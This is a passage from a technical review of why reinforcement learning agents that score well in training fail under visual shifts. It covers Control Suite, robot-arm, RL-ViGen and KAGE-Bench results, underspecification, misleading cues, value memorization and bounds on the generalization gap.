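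With hard videos, the best walking score in these experiments was SODA's 381, compared with DrQ's 104. That 277-point difference accounts for part of DrQ's 788-point gap, and the remaining 511 points could come from the agent, the hidden floor or both. On the standing task with hard videos, SVEA scored 834 and DrQ scored 289, so the images contain most of what an agent needs to keep the walker upright. Hard colors and easy videos are better evidence of what agents learn, although returns fall furthest with hard videos.

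### A simulated robot arm

The drop also occurs outside the Control Suite. Hansen and colleagues trained DrQ on three tasks with a simulated robot arm: reaching for a red mark, following a moving mark, and pushing a cube onto a mark. They then tested it in 25 scenes with different colors, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. An attempt at either of the first two tasks counted as a success if the gripper was at the mark for at least half of the episode. For the pushing task, the cube had to be at the mark for at least a quarter of the episode.

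| Task | Success rate, training scene | Success rate, new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Follow a moving mark | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Push a cube | 0.76 | 0.26 |

The success rate fell the most in pushing, by about two thirds. In an earlier version of the pushing task, Hansen and Wang found that an agent equivalent to RAD earned a return of 14.5 in training, 7.2 with random colors and 0.9 with video backgrounds. (The agent earned 1 for each of the 50 steps in which the cube was at the goal, minus a small penalty for distance.) Both experiments also moved the camera, so we can't tell from them how much the changes in colors and backgrounds alone would lower performance.

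### Equal training returns, unequal test returns

A large gap in one agent shows that it failed to generalize, but comparing agents with similar training returns gives more direct evidence that training return didn't determine how well they generalized. Results from Hansen and colleagues allow this comparison. They trained 12 variants of SVEA, DrQ and RAD on the walking task and measured each in the training scene and with hard colors. Some variants replaced the convolutional encoder with a vision transformer, which cuts the image stack into patches and learns how to combine information across them. The table lists the seven variants that scored above 800 in training, in order of training return.

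| Agent | Encoder | Training return | Return with hard colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA, altered images in every part of training | Convolutional | 927 | 599 |
| DrQ | Transformer | 920 | 94 |
| SVEA | Transformer | 918 | 877 |
| DrQ | Convolutional | 892 | 520 |
| RAD | Convolutional | 883 | 400 |
| SVEA, altered images also in the critic's targets | Convolutional | 872 | 605 |
| SVEA | Convolutional | 833 | 760 |

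The training returns all lie within 94 points of each other, while the test returns range from 94 to 877. The two transformer agents, SVEA and DrQ, match the hypothetical agents A and B from the first section almost exactly. They have the same encoder architecture and nearly the same training return, and Hansen and colleagues describe their sample efficiency as comparable. With new colors, SVEA lost 41 points and DrQ lost 826. Of the seven variants, the one with the lowest training return had the second-highest test return.

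These results cover one task and one kind of visual shift, with five runs per agent. These limits could not plausibly explain the 783-point difference between the transformer agents, whose standard deviations in the test were 54 and 18. The paper also gives two figures for the convolutional DrQ's test return, 569 in one passage and 520 in the tables.

The other five variants scored between 260 and 771 in training and between 246 and 569 in the test, and none matched the best test scores in the table. One of them, a transformer DrQ trained on heavily altered images, scored 286 in the training scene and 470 in the recolored ones. Its generalization gap is negative, but it walks poorly in both. On two of the robot arm tasks, an augmented DrQ also did better in the new scenes than in the training scene. Hansen and colleagues suggest that this happened because the agent had learned only from altered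 images.

### Fast learners on other tasks

In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern on a wider range of tasks, covering robot locomotion, table-top manipulation, a dexterous robot hand, driving and indoor navigation. They put eight agents into one code base, trained each in a fixed scene, and tested it zero-shot with five random seeds. They also simplified CURL by using one encoder for both queries and keys, which brought its sample efficiency up to about that of DrQ-v2.

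DrQ-v2 and CURL learned fastest on the table-top tasks, such as opening a door or lifting an object, but struggled in new visual conditions. PIE-G, whose encoder was pretrained on a large collection of photographs, performed best in those conditions. Two other agents designed for generalization came close to it in the milder test scenes, while the remaining agents also struggled.

DrQ-v2 and CURL also learned fastest on the tasks with a four-legged robot. However, the hard test scenes for these tasks included robots whose color closely matched their surroundings, so low scores may be partly due to the robot being hard to see in the images.

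On the robot-hand tasks, agents that trained on heavily altered images learned about as fast as those that used only small random shifts. All the agents built on VRL3, an algorithm with a safeguard against runaway Q-values. They differed considerably in how well they generalized to new scenes. PIE-G again adapted best, while CURL and the basic VRL3 agent had difficulty. Fast learning and good generalization therefore do not always conflict, and their apparent conflict on other tasks may depend on the learning algorithm.

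The driving task produced an odd exception, in which DrQ was somewhat robust to new weather and lighting. Yuan and colleagues suspect that its policy had collapsed into choosing actions from a single distribution whatever the image showed. If so, the visual changes couldn't lower its return because the policy wasn't using the images.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that better training performance alone doesn't guarantee better generalization. Some of their other tests are less relevant to that claim because they change more than the renderer. In one, the agents switched to a different robot arm, and in another they drove through tunnels and roundabouts after training on highways. Every agent did poorly on these tests.

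They also warn that researchers may be tailoring methods to a few popular benchmarks. Because the test scenes are public, researchers can choose training alterations that resemble the random colors or videos used in the test. This could inflate the scores of later methods such as SODA and SVEA. It is less of a concern for CURL, RAD and DrQ, which predate Hansen and Wang's benchmark. It also doesn't undermine the comparison between the two transformer agents. Even if SVEA's designers had chosen their alterations with the recolored scenes in mind, the difference still would not have been visible in the two training returns.

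### Changing one visual property at a time

A new video changes color, texture and movement together, so it's impossible to tell from a drop in return alone which change caused it. KAGE-Bench, by Cherepanov and colleagues, varies one property at a time in a simple two-dimensional platform game. The player sees a single 128-by-128-pixel image and can move left, move right and jump. It earns reward for covering new ground and loses a little for jumping, standing still and taking time. An episode counts as a success if the player travels at least 490 units, nearly the whole course.

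The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings in six groups. The two settings in a pair differ in only one visual parameter. Cherepanov and colleagues trained an agent with a convolutional network and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that learns from fresh batches of experience instead of a replay buffer. They ran ten random seeds per pair, each for 25 million steps. At regular intervals, they tested the current policy in both settings, with 128 episodes per test.

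| What changes | Pairs | Success, training | Success, test | Distance, training | Distance, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 397 | 387 |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 463 | 323 |
| Extra figures or shapes | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 414 | 397 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 426 | 338 |
| Image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 431 | 381 |
| Color of the level | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 452 | 434 |

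Filters, which alter properties such as brightness, contrast or hue across the whole image, reduced the success rate the most, though the agent still covered 88 percent of its training distance. When Cherepanov and colleagues removed all color from the image, the average distance fell only from 499 to 436, but the agent almost never finished, with its success rate falling from 1.00 to 0.02. With random color jitter, the average distance rose slightly, from 407 to 421, while the success rate fell from 0.80 to 0.07.

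The success measure has a sharp threshold near the end of the course, so a modest loss of distance can turn nearly every success into a failure. A player that holds down right and jump without looking at the image succeeds 59 percent of the time, well above the trained agent's rate under new filters or lighting. But the blind player's return is about −5,000 because constant jumping is penalized, while the trained agent averages −652 under new filters. Cherepanov and colleagues report distance, success and return together because each is incomplete on its own.

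### What the averages conceal

Test success averaged 0.42 across the ten background pairs, but it was at most 0.07 in five of them and at least 0.65 in the other five. All five failures came from agents trained on a plain black background. Changing black to purple reduced success from 0.90 to 0.07, while swapping one photograph for another reduced it only from 0.94 to 0.85. The drop depends on the training background as well as the new one, and background changes vary too much to have a typical drop.

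Cherepanov and colleagues picked the 34 pairs after a trial run with the same type of PPO agent, aiming for a mix of mild and severe gaps, so the averages partly reflect their selection. They caution that different changes might be hardest for another agent, and that the game is far simpler than a realistic scene.

Some runs never learned the game, which also affects the averages. For the color-jitter pair, training success was 0.80 with a standard error of 0.13, exactly what eight perfect runs and two complete failures would give. If the two failed runs also scored zero in the test, success among the eight that learned fell from 1.00 to about 0.09. The failed runs have no gap between training and test success, so including them makes the average gap smaller than it is for agents that can play.

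### Taking the best score from each run

KAGE-Bench also has an unusual scoring rule. For each run, Cherepanov and colleagues take the highest value each measure reaches at any checkpoint, separately for the training and test settings, and then average these maximums over the ten seeds. They chose this rule because test performance can peak at different times in different runs, and they wanted to know how well an agent could transfer at its best.

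Under this rule, the training and test scores can come from different policies. For agent B in the first section, the rule would pair the training return of 900 from the last checkpoint with the new-background return of 240 from the first checkpoint. The reported gap would be 660, although the final policy's gap is 700. In other cases the rule could make the gap larger, since it also picks the best training score.

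The reported test scores are optimistic because finding the best test checkpoint requires access to the test scenes, which a user in a new setting wouldn't have. This makes the severe failures more convincing. Under a reversed hue, even the best checkpoint almost never finished the course, with a success rate of 0.01 averaged over the seeds.

Cherepanov and colleagues also tried other agents on eight of the hardest pairs. CURL and DrQ never learned the game, so their results can't be used to judge generalization. A version of PPO that covered random patches of its training images with solid color reached a training success of 1.00 on all eight pairs. On seven of them it also did better than plain PPO in the test, though large gaps between training and test success remained. On the eighth, where the level changed from cyan to red, it had higher training success than plain PPO (1.00 versus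 0.86) but lower test success (0.04 versus 0.32).

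## Why a high training return permits reliance on irrelevant pixels

The transformer versions of SVEA and DrQ had nearly equal training returns but very different returns in recolored scenes. The training returns couldn't have revealed this difference because they depend only on how an agent acts on training images. Suppose two policies choose actions with the same probabilities for every image that the training renderer can produce. From the same latent state, both receive the same images, act in the same way and reach the same next states with the same probabilities. This repeats at every step, so

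if π(a | o) = π′(a | o) for every training image o and every action a, then J(π; train) = J(π′; train).

The condition says nothing about other images, so one policy might walk well on a red floor while the other falls over.

Sample efficiency and asymptotic return don't reveal such differences either, because both are calculated from training returns alone. Further training in the same scene adds new poses, but the renderer stays the same. It may still change what the agent does on a red floor, because the same network weights process all images, but the training return doesn't measure whether that change helps or hurts.

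A high training return leaves much of a policy's behavior undetermined. The number of possible inputs with 63,504 pixel values at 256 levels each has about 153,000 digits, and an agent sees at most a few hundred thousand of these inputs in a typical run. Most of the inputs it never sees are meaningless noise, but they also include every recolored version of the training scene. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many policies might fit the observed data, while few capture the environment's true mechanisms.

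### Two ways to fail with a perfect training score

For example, in a task with a single decision, the correct action x is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The image shows x as an arrow pointing left or right on a background of shade b. The correct action depends only on the arrow, so the shade is irrelevant.

In case one, b always equals x during training, so the policies sign(x) and sign(b) both choose correctly 100% of the time. If the shade b becomes random after training, sign(x) still scores 100%, but sign(b) drops to 50%.

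Gradient descent doesn't resolve the tie. Suppose the agent computes a score z = ux + vb and acts on its sign, and that training adjusts u and v to reduce a smooth loss L(z). The gradients are

∂L/∂u = L′(z)x and ∂L/∂v = L′(z)b.

Since b = x in training, these are equal, so u and v change by the same amount and their difference stays constant. If the agent starts with u = 0 and v = 2, v stays 2 above u however long training lasts. When the arrow and shade later disagree, b = −x and the score is (u − v)x = −2x, which always has the wrong sign. An agent that starts with u = 2 and v = 0 gets the same training score but is always right when the arrow and shade disagree, so which agent generalizes here depends on the starting weights, which have nothing to do with the task.

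In case two, the shade has a constant value b₀ throughout training, and the policy is

sign(x + w(b − b₀)).

The gradient with respect to w contains the factor b − b₀, which is zero for every training image, so if w starts at 3, it stays at 3. The policy is still always correct in training because the term w(b − b₀) is zero there too. At a new shade b = b₀ + 1, the score is x + 3, which is 2 or 4, so the policy always chooses +1 and is correct half the time.

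The first failure comes from a misleading cue, a feature that predicted the right action in training but stops doing so. The second is an unconstrained response, because training never determined how the agent should react to a change in shade. The shade carried no information during training, so the agent had no incentive to use it, and even a careful search for features that correlate with reward would not have revealed the problem.

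An unconstrained response need not be harmful. The action in case two stays correct while |w(b − b₀)| < 1, so an agent with w = 0.5 still acts correctly when the shade changes by one unit but can fail when it changes by three. A penalty on large weights would also shrink w toward zero, but that preference for small weights would come from the designer's choice of penalty, not the reward.

### Timers, paddles and shadows

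In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied agents that rely on image properties that are irrelevant to the underlying dynamics, which they call observational overfitting. In one example, they trained an agent to play the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where it earned reward for moving to the right. They trained it on 47 levels until it reached a reward of 5,000, then tested it on 11 others.

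"Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning" presents saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each part of an image affects a network's output, for an agent trained to play Sonic the Hedgehog. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, as well as clouds and textures in the background. Because the game is deterministic, an agent that plays a level the same way each time reaches the same place at the same time, so it can use the timer to choose its next action. The background moves backward as Sonic moves forward, so it also correlates with progress.

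Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached 5,000. When they instead covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network architecture and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. These levels differed in layout as well as appearance, so the test scores don't isolate the effect of appearance.

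The scoreboard experiments are stronger evidence than the saliency maps, because maps can be hard to interpret and removing or changing a suspected cue is a more direct test. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined a Pong agent that won over 95% of its games. As the ball approached, the map showed the agent responding to little besides its own paddle, and not even to the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that other Pong agents can learn to position their paddles by watching the opponent's, because the built-in opponent always follows the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) notes that such an agent may appear to be tracking the ball.

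In the Control Suite, Hansen and Wang suggest that the shadows their baseline agents relied on may correlate with reward, and they attribute the large drop in performance with hard video backgrounds to observational overfitting. They don't report how strongly the agents relied on shadows or how much this reduced return. The idea is plausible because a walker's shadow moves with its body and can help reveal its pose. But when the pose is visible in the body itself, the agent doesn't need the shadow to choose the best action. An agent that reads the pose partly from the shadow may do well in training and then fail when a video replaces the floor where the shadow fell.

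Shadows and game timers are misleading cues because they change along with the latent state during training. A floor whose color never changes, however, can't help the agent choose between actions, so if the agent fails on a red floor, it is more likely because training never constrained its response to red. A single new video can cause both failures by removing the shadow and introducing colors the encoder has never processed.

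### Many solutions with the same score

Song and colleagues also studied a linear-quadratic regulator, a control problem in which the state changes linearly and the agent tries to keep a quadratic cost low. They could write down the competing solutions to this problem exactly. Their agent received two encodings of the state s. The first, W_c s, had 100 numbers and used the same matrix W_c in every level. The second, W_θ s, had 1,000 numbers and used a different random matrix W_θ in each level. Either encoding contained enough information to compute the best action, P⋆s.

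With one training level, an agent can take a share α of its action from the constant encoding and the remaining 1 − α from the level-specific one:

a = α P⋆W_cᵀ(W_c s) + (1 − α) P⋆W_θᵀ(W_θ s) = P⋆s.

Every value of α gives the optimal training cost. In a new level with matrix W_θ′, only the policy with α = 1 is guaranteed to remain optimal, because the second term now applies the old decoder to a new encoding. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent from random starting weights can't remove the level-specific part, so a generalization gap must exist. Gradient descent preserves this part just as it preserved the difference u − v in the smaller system of case one.

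In the full problem, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. Adding linear layers to the policy shrank the gap, even though a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can. The extra layers changed which of the equally good solutions training reached.

Song and colleagues found a similar spread among larger networks on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. They trained 16 architectures, mostly borrowed from image classification, on 100 levels. Thirteen reached a training score of 10.0, rounded to the nearest half point, but their test scores ranged from 3.0 to 6.5. CoinRun's levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so these results don't isolate the effect of visual changes.

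The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different predictors that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. One of their examples is a forecast made early in an epidemic, when the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.3 per day fits both β = 0.5 with D = 5 days and β = 0.4 with D = 10 days, but each person initially infects 2.5 others in the first case and 4 in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that models with identical fits to the early data could predict peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

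They also built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, using different choices among markers that tend to occur together. The predictors performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied much more on data from people outside that group. The rank correlation between performance on the two datasets was only 0.135. In another experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, but the classifiers still differed substantially in how well they classified altered images.

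D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the best predictor for the training data has to use a feature that later causes errors. Neither of the arrow examples involves such a conflict. The policy sign(x) earns as much training return as any other, so an agent could generalize without giving up any return, but the training return doesn't favor that policy over the alternatives that match it. A structural conflict can arise for the value function even when there is none for the policy.

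### Value functions that memorize scenes

A policy only has to pick an action, but a value function has to estimate how much reward is still to come. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates the difference with two levels of the Procgen game Ninja. The character, platform and bombs are arranged the same way in both opening images, but one background is black and the other is blue. The correct action in both is to move right. A trained agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50, and earns 10 points at the goal.

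With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the first opening is worth 10 × 0.99²⁴, or about 7.9, and the second is worth 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6.1. The visible arrangement doesn't explain the difference, because the rest of the level is off screen. To predict both values accurately, the network has to recognize the level, and the background is an easy way to do that. If the policy uses the same encoder, the policy's features may then depend on the background.

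To test this, Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of each game. Agents trained on more levels did better on new ones, but their value estimates had larger errors at the end of training. More levels also make memorization harder and provide more varied experience, so this correlation alone doesn't show that accurate values cause poor generalization.

Raileanu and Fergus got more informative results with DAAC, an agent that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions. The action network also learns to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behavior. Moving right can have the same advantage in both Ninja levels even though the levels' values differ. Test performance fell when they trained the action network to predict value instead of advantage, and also when they kept the advantage but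 used a single shared network.

"Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" compared DAAC with PPG, an agent designed for sample efficiency, on the 16 Procgen games. On a scale where PPO scores 100, PPG scored 144.5 on the training levels and DAAC scored 131.0. On the test distribution, PPG scored 152.2 and DAAC scored 162.3. The agent with the higher training score therefore had the lower test score, though both did better than PPO on both measures.

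Value memorization requires several training scenes whose appearance helps predict their value. CURL and DrQ usually train in one Control Suite scene with a fixed episode length, so the critic has no separate levels to distinguish. Something else must explain why they fail on new backgrounds, although value memorization could matter if each training episode had a different background.

### What temporal-difference learning fits first

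Another possible cause is how critics learn. CURL and DrQ use temporal-difference learning, in which the training target includes the critic's own estimate of future return. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) shows that temporal-difference learning makes a critic correct some errors much sooner than others.

The critic first removes errors that vary sharply from one state to the next, while errors shared by many states remain. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99. If every value estimate is 10 too low, the target is 9.9 too low, so the target and the estimate differ by only 0.1 and the critic learns slowly. If the estimate is 10 too low in one state and 10 too high in the next, the difference is 19.9 and the critic makes a large correction.

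Lyle and colleagues derive the rates for a simple value table. They split the error into patterns, each with an eigenvalue λ of the matrix of transition probabilities. A pattern that is constant across states has λ = 1, and one that flips sign at each step has λ = −1. After training time t, the remaining error in a pattern is

error(t) = exp(−t(1 − γλ)) · error(0).

With γ = 0.99 and t = 1, 99% of the constant error remains, compared with 14% of the alternating error. If the critic learned from complete returns instead of its own estimates, 37% of each error would remain.

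A neural network usually generalizes by giving similar inputs similar outputs, but here it must fit abrupt differences in value early, before it has learned the broad structure of the value function. Lyle and colleagues argue that this pushes the network toward treating states separately, as a lookup table would. To test this, they measured how much an update for one observation changed the values of others. In Atari games with frequent rewards, this influence became weaker during training than in a network with random weights, but it remained strong when there was no reward to fit.

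These measurements concern observations from the training environment, so they don't show directly what happens when the floor changes color. Random shifts also keep DrQ's critic from fitting some of the noise in its early targets, which may weaken the effect. But Lyle and colleagues also compared how networks with similar training behavior perform on new levels. They used distillation, training fresh networks to copy the action probabilities of trained PPO agents on stored observations from the training levels. The fresh networks received no images from the test levels, yet in several Procgen games they scored considerably higher there than the agents they had copied. The benefit varied considerably between games, and because copying is never exact, small differences in behavior on the training images could contribute to it.

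### When the best training policy is not the best choice

When training leaves several possibilities open about how a new environment works, an agent could take that uncertainty into account. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning ignores this uncertainty, so the policy with the highest training return can be a poor choice for a new environment.

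Ghosh et al. (2021) give the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time, or read a map at the entrance. With enough practice in a few zoos, the robot can learn to read their maps perfectly, so map reading gives the highest training return. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is the better strategy in a new zoo. The new map contains all the necessary information, but the robot hasn't seen enough maps to interpret it reliably.

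Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as a partially observed task, one in which the agent's observations don't reveal everything it needs to know. Let D be the agent's training experience and M an environment that is consistent with it. Given a prior belief about which environments are likely, D determines a posterior distribution P(M | D). In what they call the epistemic POMDP (partially observed Markov decision process), each episode starts by drawing one environment from this distribution, without telling the agent which. If the prior is right, a policy's expected test return is

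E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D).

Maximizing the average return across possible environments can require different behavior from maximizing the return in the training environment. It may even require actions that are suboptimal in every possible environment. For example, an agent may need to look through windows even though every zoo has a readable map.

Ghosh and colleagues gave an agent a picture of a piece of clothing and had it guess the label until it was right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. A standard agent, DQN, learned to give the correct label immediately for every training picture. When it misclassified a new picture, it repeated the same wrong answer. Two modified versions performed equally well in training but better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a mistake, and the other tried labels in order from most to least likely.

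Repeating a wrong guess can greatly reduce an agent's return. Suppose an agent loses one point per wrong guess, the discount factor is 0.99, and its first guess is right for 90% of new pictures. If it repeats each wrong guess forever, it loses 100 discounted points on each picture it gets wrong, or 10 points per picture on average. If it switches to its second guess and that is always right, the average loss falls to 0.1. Training gives the agent no incentive to learn to switch because it no longer makes mistakes on the training pictures.

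In case one, the training data fit both the rule that the correct action is x and the rule that it is b. When a new image shows a right arrow and a left shade, an agent that considers both rules possible could try one and switch if it fails. A policy like CURL's or DrQ's can't easily do this, because it sees only three frames at a time and receives no reward signal in a zero-shot test. Random actions would sometimes help, and SAC's entropy bonus encourages them during training. However, Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy with such general-purpose randomness can still perform arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy, because the randomness isn't matched to what the agent is uncertain about.

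In D'Amour and colleagues' account of underspecification, an underspecified procedure returns one of many solutions that fit. The epistemic POMDP adds a description of how an agent should act when it doesn't know which solution is right. Some visual shifts may still be solvable, because if a single policy is best in all the possible environments, the agent can follow it. For a walker in front of new wallpaper, such a policy exists as long as the best action for each image is the same under every renderer the agent might face, but the agent may still fail to find that policy.

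Ghosh and colleagues also tested a practical approximation called LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalizes disagreement between them, and combines them into one policy that keeps any action at least one of them favors. With 200 training levels, LEEP had clearly higher test returns than PPO in three of four Procgen games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of the Maze game, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of its random starting policy, a decline that LEEP avoided. More training can therefore worsen performance on new levels, though these levels differed in layout as well as appearance.

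### Whether fast learners have found the true causes

A walker's controller needs to know the angles of the legs, and a fixed background doesn't reveal them. An agent that earns a return of 900 in walking must therefore be getting that information from somewhere in the image. This gives some support to the argument that fast learning is a sign that an agent has found the true causes, because it couldn't master a difficult task in a few hundred episodes by relying on incidental features of the image.

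An agent can use the right information and still respond to something else as well. The policy in case two reads the arrow correctly in every training image but fails when the shade changes. An agent might also get the right information from an unreliable source, for example by inferring a leg's position partly from a shadow.

Fast learning can even be a sign of a shortcut. Return to case one, but suppose the shade is much more vivid than the arrow, so that b = 10x in training. If u and v start at zero, the gradient for v is always ten times the gradient for u, so v = 10u throughout. The score is then

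z = ux + 10u · 10x = 101ux,

and the shade supplies 100 of the 101 parts. At the start of training, the score also grows 101 times as fast as it would if the agent saw only the arrow. When the shade later points the other way, the score becomes −99ux and the agent is always wrong. In this example, the misleading cue is what makes learning fast.

Reinforcement learning can also create misleading cues that weren't there at the start. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a small maze where a green or purple signal at the entrance indicates which of two goals is correct. The agent earns 1 point for the right goal and loses 1 for the wrong one, with a small penalty for each step. At first, it has to remember the signal. Once it always takes the upper path after one color and the lower path after the other, it can choose the goal from its location alone and forget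 the signal without losing any return.

Suau and colleagues tested the agents in a version of the maze with ice that pushed them from one path to the other. PPO's test return first rose along with its training return, then fell as the agent settled on its preferred paths, so it had evidently used the signal at first and later stopped. DQN, which learns from a replay buffer, still did well in both versions when the buffer held 100,000 steps. When the buffer held only the latest 10,000, the test return fell because the buffer contained little besides the agent's recent behavior.

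This is encouraging for CURL and DrQ, which also learn from large replay buffers. But the ice changes the agent's path, not the appearance of the maze. *Breaking Habits* (2025) also distinguishes new trajectories from new observations. A large buffer preserves a variety of paths, but if every path runs through the same scene, the buffer contains no variety in color or lighting.

More recent work also suggests that competence may not protect against shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) examined language-based agents that learned through reinforcement learning when to use tools. Some learned to choose a tool because of a superficial cue in the prompt, and agents appeared to become more susceptible to this as they got better at using the tool. The problem largely disappeared when the cue matched the task less than about 80% of the time. A reward for using the tool only when necessary eliminated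 the shortcuts without reducing task performance. These agents read text, so the 80% threshold may not apply to images.

*Visionary-R1* (2025) found a related problem in models trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions about pictures. A model could ignore the picture and still answer simple training questions correctly by using patterns in the wording as a shortcut.

*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) notes that shortcut learning in robots has only recently begun to receive attention. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one of the clearer examples, in which a robot learned to take books from a shelf by imitating demonstrations, so it isn't evidence about reinforcement learning. The demonstrations showed two ways of removing a book in equal numbers, but each appeared more often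 with a particular background color. Against a white background, the robot often pulled the book out horizontally even when another book was stacked on top, causing the top book to fall. The robot's success rate rose from 44% to 84% after the researchers identified the harmful demonstrations and rebalanced the data.

Researchers can test whether an agent is following a cue or the task by separating the two. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for robots that follow verbal instructions. If training always paired instruction A with visual cue A and instruction B with visual cue B, the test swaps the cues. The study measures how often the robot completes the instructed task and how often it attempts the task that matches the cue. The second measure, called the shortcut rate, distinguishes robots that followed the wrong cue from those that failed for some other reason.

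## How a changed image becomes a lost return

A fixed policy loses return under a visual shift when the encoder turns an unfamiliar image into different features and the policy picks a different action as a result. That action can lead to a different next state, which the agent also sees through an unfamiliar image. Return can stay intact despite a large change in the features if the change doesn't affect the policy's actions, but even one slightly different action can make a walker fall.

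### A new renderer amounts to a new policy

A pixel policy π(a | o) picks actions from images, but the dynamics and reward depend only on the latent state and the action. Cherepanov and colleagues connect the two by averaging over the images that a latent state can produce:

π_ξ(a | s) = ∫ π(a | o) O_ξ(do | s).

The induced state policy π_ξ averages the policy's response over the images that the renderer ξ can produce from state s, according to the probability of each image. Suppose a player in a platform game stands at the edge of a gap. The renderer draws a dark background 70% of the time and a bright one otherwise. If the policy jumps with probability 0.9 in the dark image and 0.2 in the bright one, the induced probability of jumping is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A renderer that always draws the bright background lowers this probability to 0.2, even though the policy's weights are the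 same.

Cherepanov and colleagues' theorem is that running the pixel policy under ξ gives the same distribution of states and actions as running π_ξ directly on the latent states. The proof follows a single time step. The state produces an image, the image produces an action, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Since the image affects the future only through the action, averaging over images leaves the rest of the episode unchanged. The two policies therefore have the same return, and also the same distance traveled and success rate. If π_train and π_eval are the induced policies under the training and test renderers, the generalization gap is

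Δ(π) = J(π_train) − J(π_eval),

which is the difference in return between two policies in the same latent environment.

The theorem covers only policies without memory, which choose each action from the current image alone. The proof needs this restriction because a policy that remembers earlier images could reach the same latent state by two routes and act differently each time, so the current state would not determine its action probabilities. The PPO agent in KAGE-Bench acts on one image at a time, so it meets the no-memory requirement. CURL and DrQ act on three consecutive images, so for them the state in the theorem has to include the last three latent states. With a video background, the state also has to include the current position in the video, because each frame depends on the one before.

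The theorem holds whether the visual shift is harmless or disastrous. How much π_eval differs from π_train depends on how the encoder and policy network process the new images.

### From images to features

In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) examined how visual shifts move an encoder's features. They trained an agent on a simple platform game, froze its encoder and collected two sets of feature vectors. In the first set, the player's position and the layout varied while the appearance stayed fixed. In the second, the latent state stayed fixed while one aspect of the appearance varied: the background, the presence of figures resembling the player, or the player's own look. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

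The ten leading directions of the first set accounted for 87.5% of the squared shift in the average features when the background changed. The share was 96.1% when figures were added and 85.2% when the player's look changed. The second set also varied mostly along the same directions as the first. Appearance never changed during training, so movement along these directions had reflected changes in the latent state. The policy network may therefore respond to a new background much as it would to a change in the player's position.

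The percentages probably overstate the pattern, because the second set shows one latent state and the first shows many. Part of the measured shift is therefore the difference between one position and the average position, which would lie along the leading directions even if the background had no effect. The match between the two sets' directions of variation is better evidence, since only the appearance varied within the second set.

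Zelezetsky and colleagues also tested the idea by adding random noise to the features during training. Noise along the leading directions, scaled to the features' usual spread, raised the peak return in altered scenes by up to 20% over plain PPO. Noise of equal size in every direction made the agent worse. This suggests that the direction of a shift matters as well as its size, although the equal noise was also out of proportion to the features' usual spread, which could explain some of the harm. Inverting all the colors or changing several aspects of the scene together moved the features in new directions, and the method helped less in those cases.

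### A bound on the gap

Lyu and colleagues derived an upper bound on the generalization gap from how far the features move. Let o and o′ be the training and test images of the same latent state, and let φ be the encoder. The representation deviation in that state is ‖φ(o′) − φ(o)‖, and ϱ is its largest value over all states.

The bound assumes that the policy and the reward are smooth. L_π is the most that the action can change per unit of change in the features, and L_r is the most that the reward can change per unit of change in the action. A visual shift then changes the action by at most L_π ϱ and the reward for one step by at most L_r L_π ϱ. Adding this up over an episode of T + 1 steps with discount factor γ gives the visual term of the bound,

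L_r L_π ϱ (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ).

Suppose the features move by at most 0.1, L_π is 2 and L_r is 0.5. The action then changes by at most 0.2 and the reward by at most 0.1 per step. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the last factor is almost exactly 100, so the visual term is about 10.

The full bound also allows for changes in the dynamics and the starting state, and for error from estimating the training return from a limited number of episodes:

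| Source of the gap | Term in the bound | Under a visual shift |
|---|---|---|
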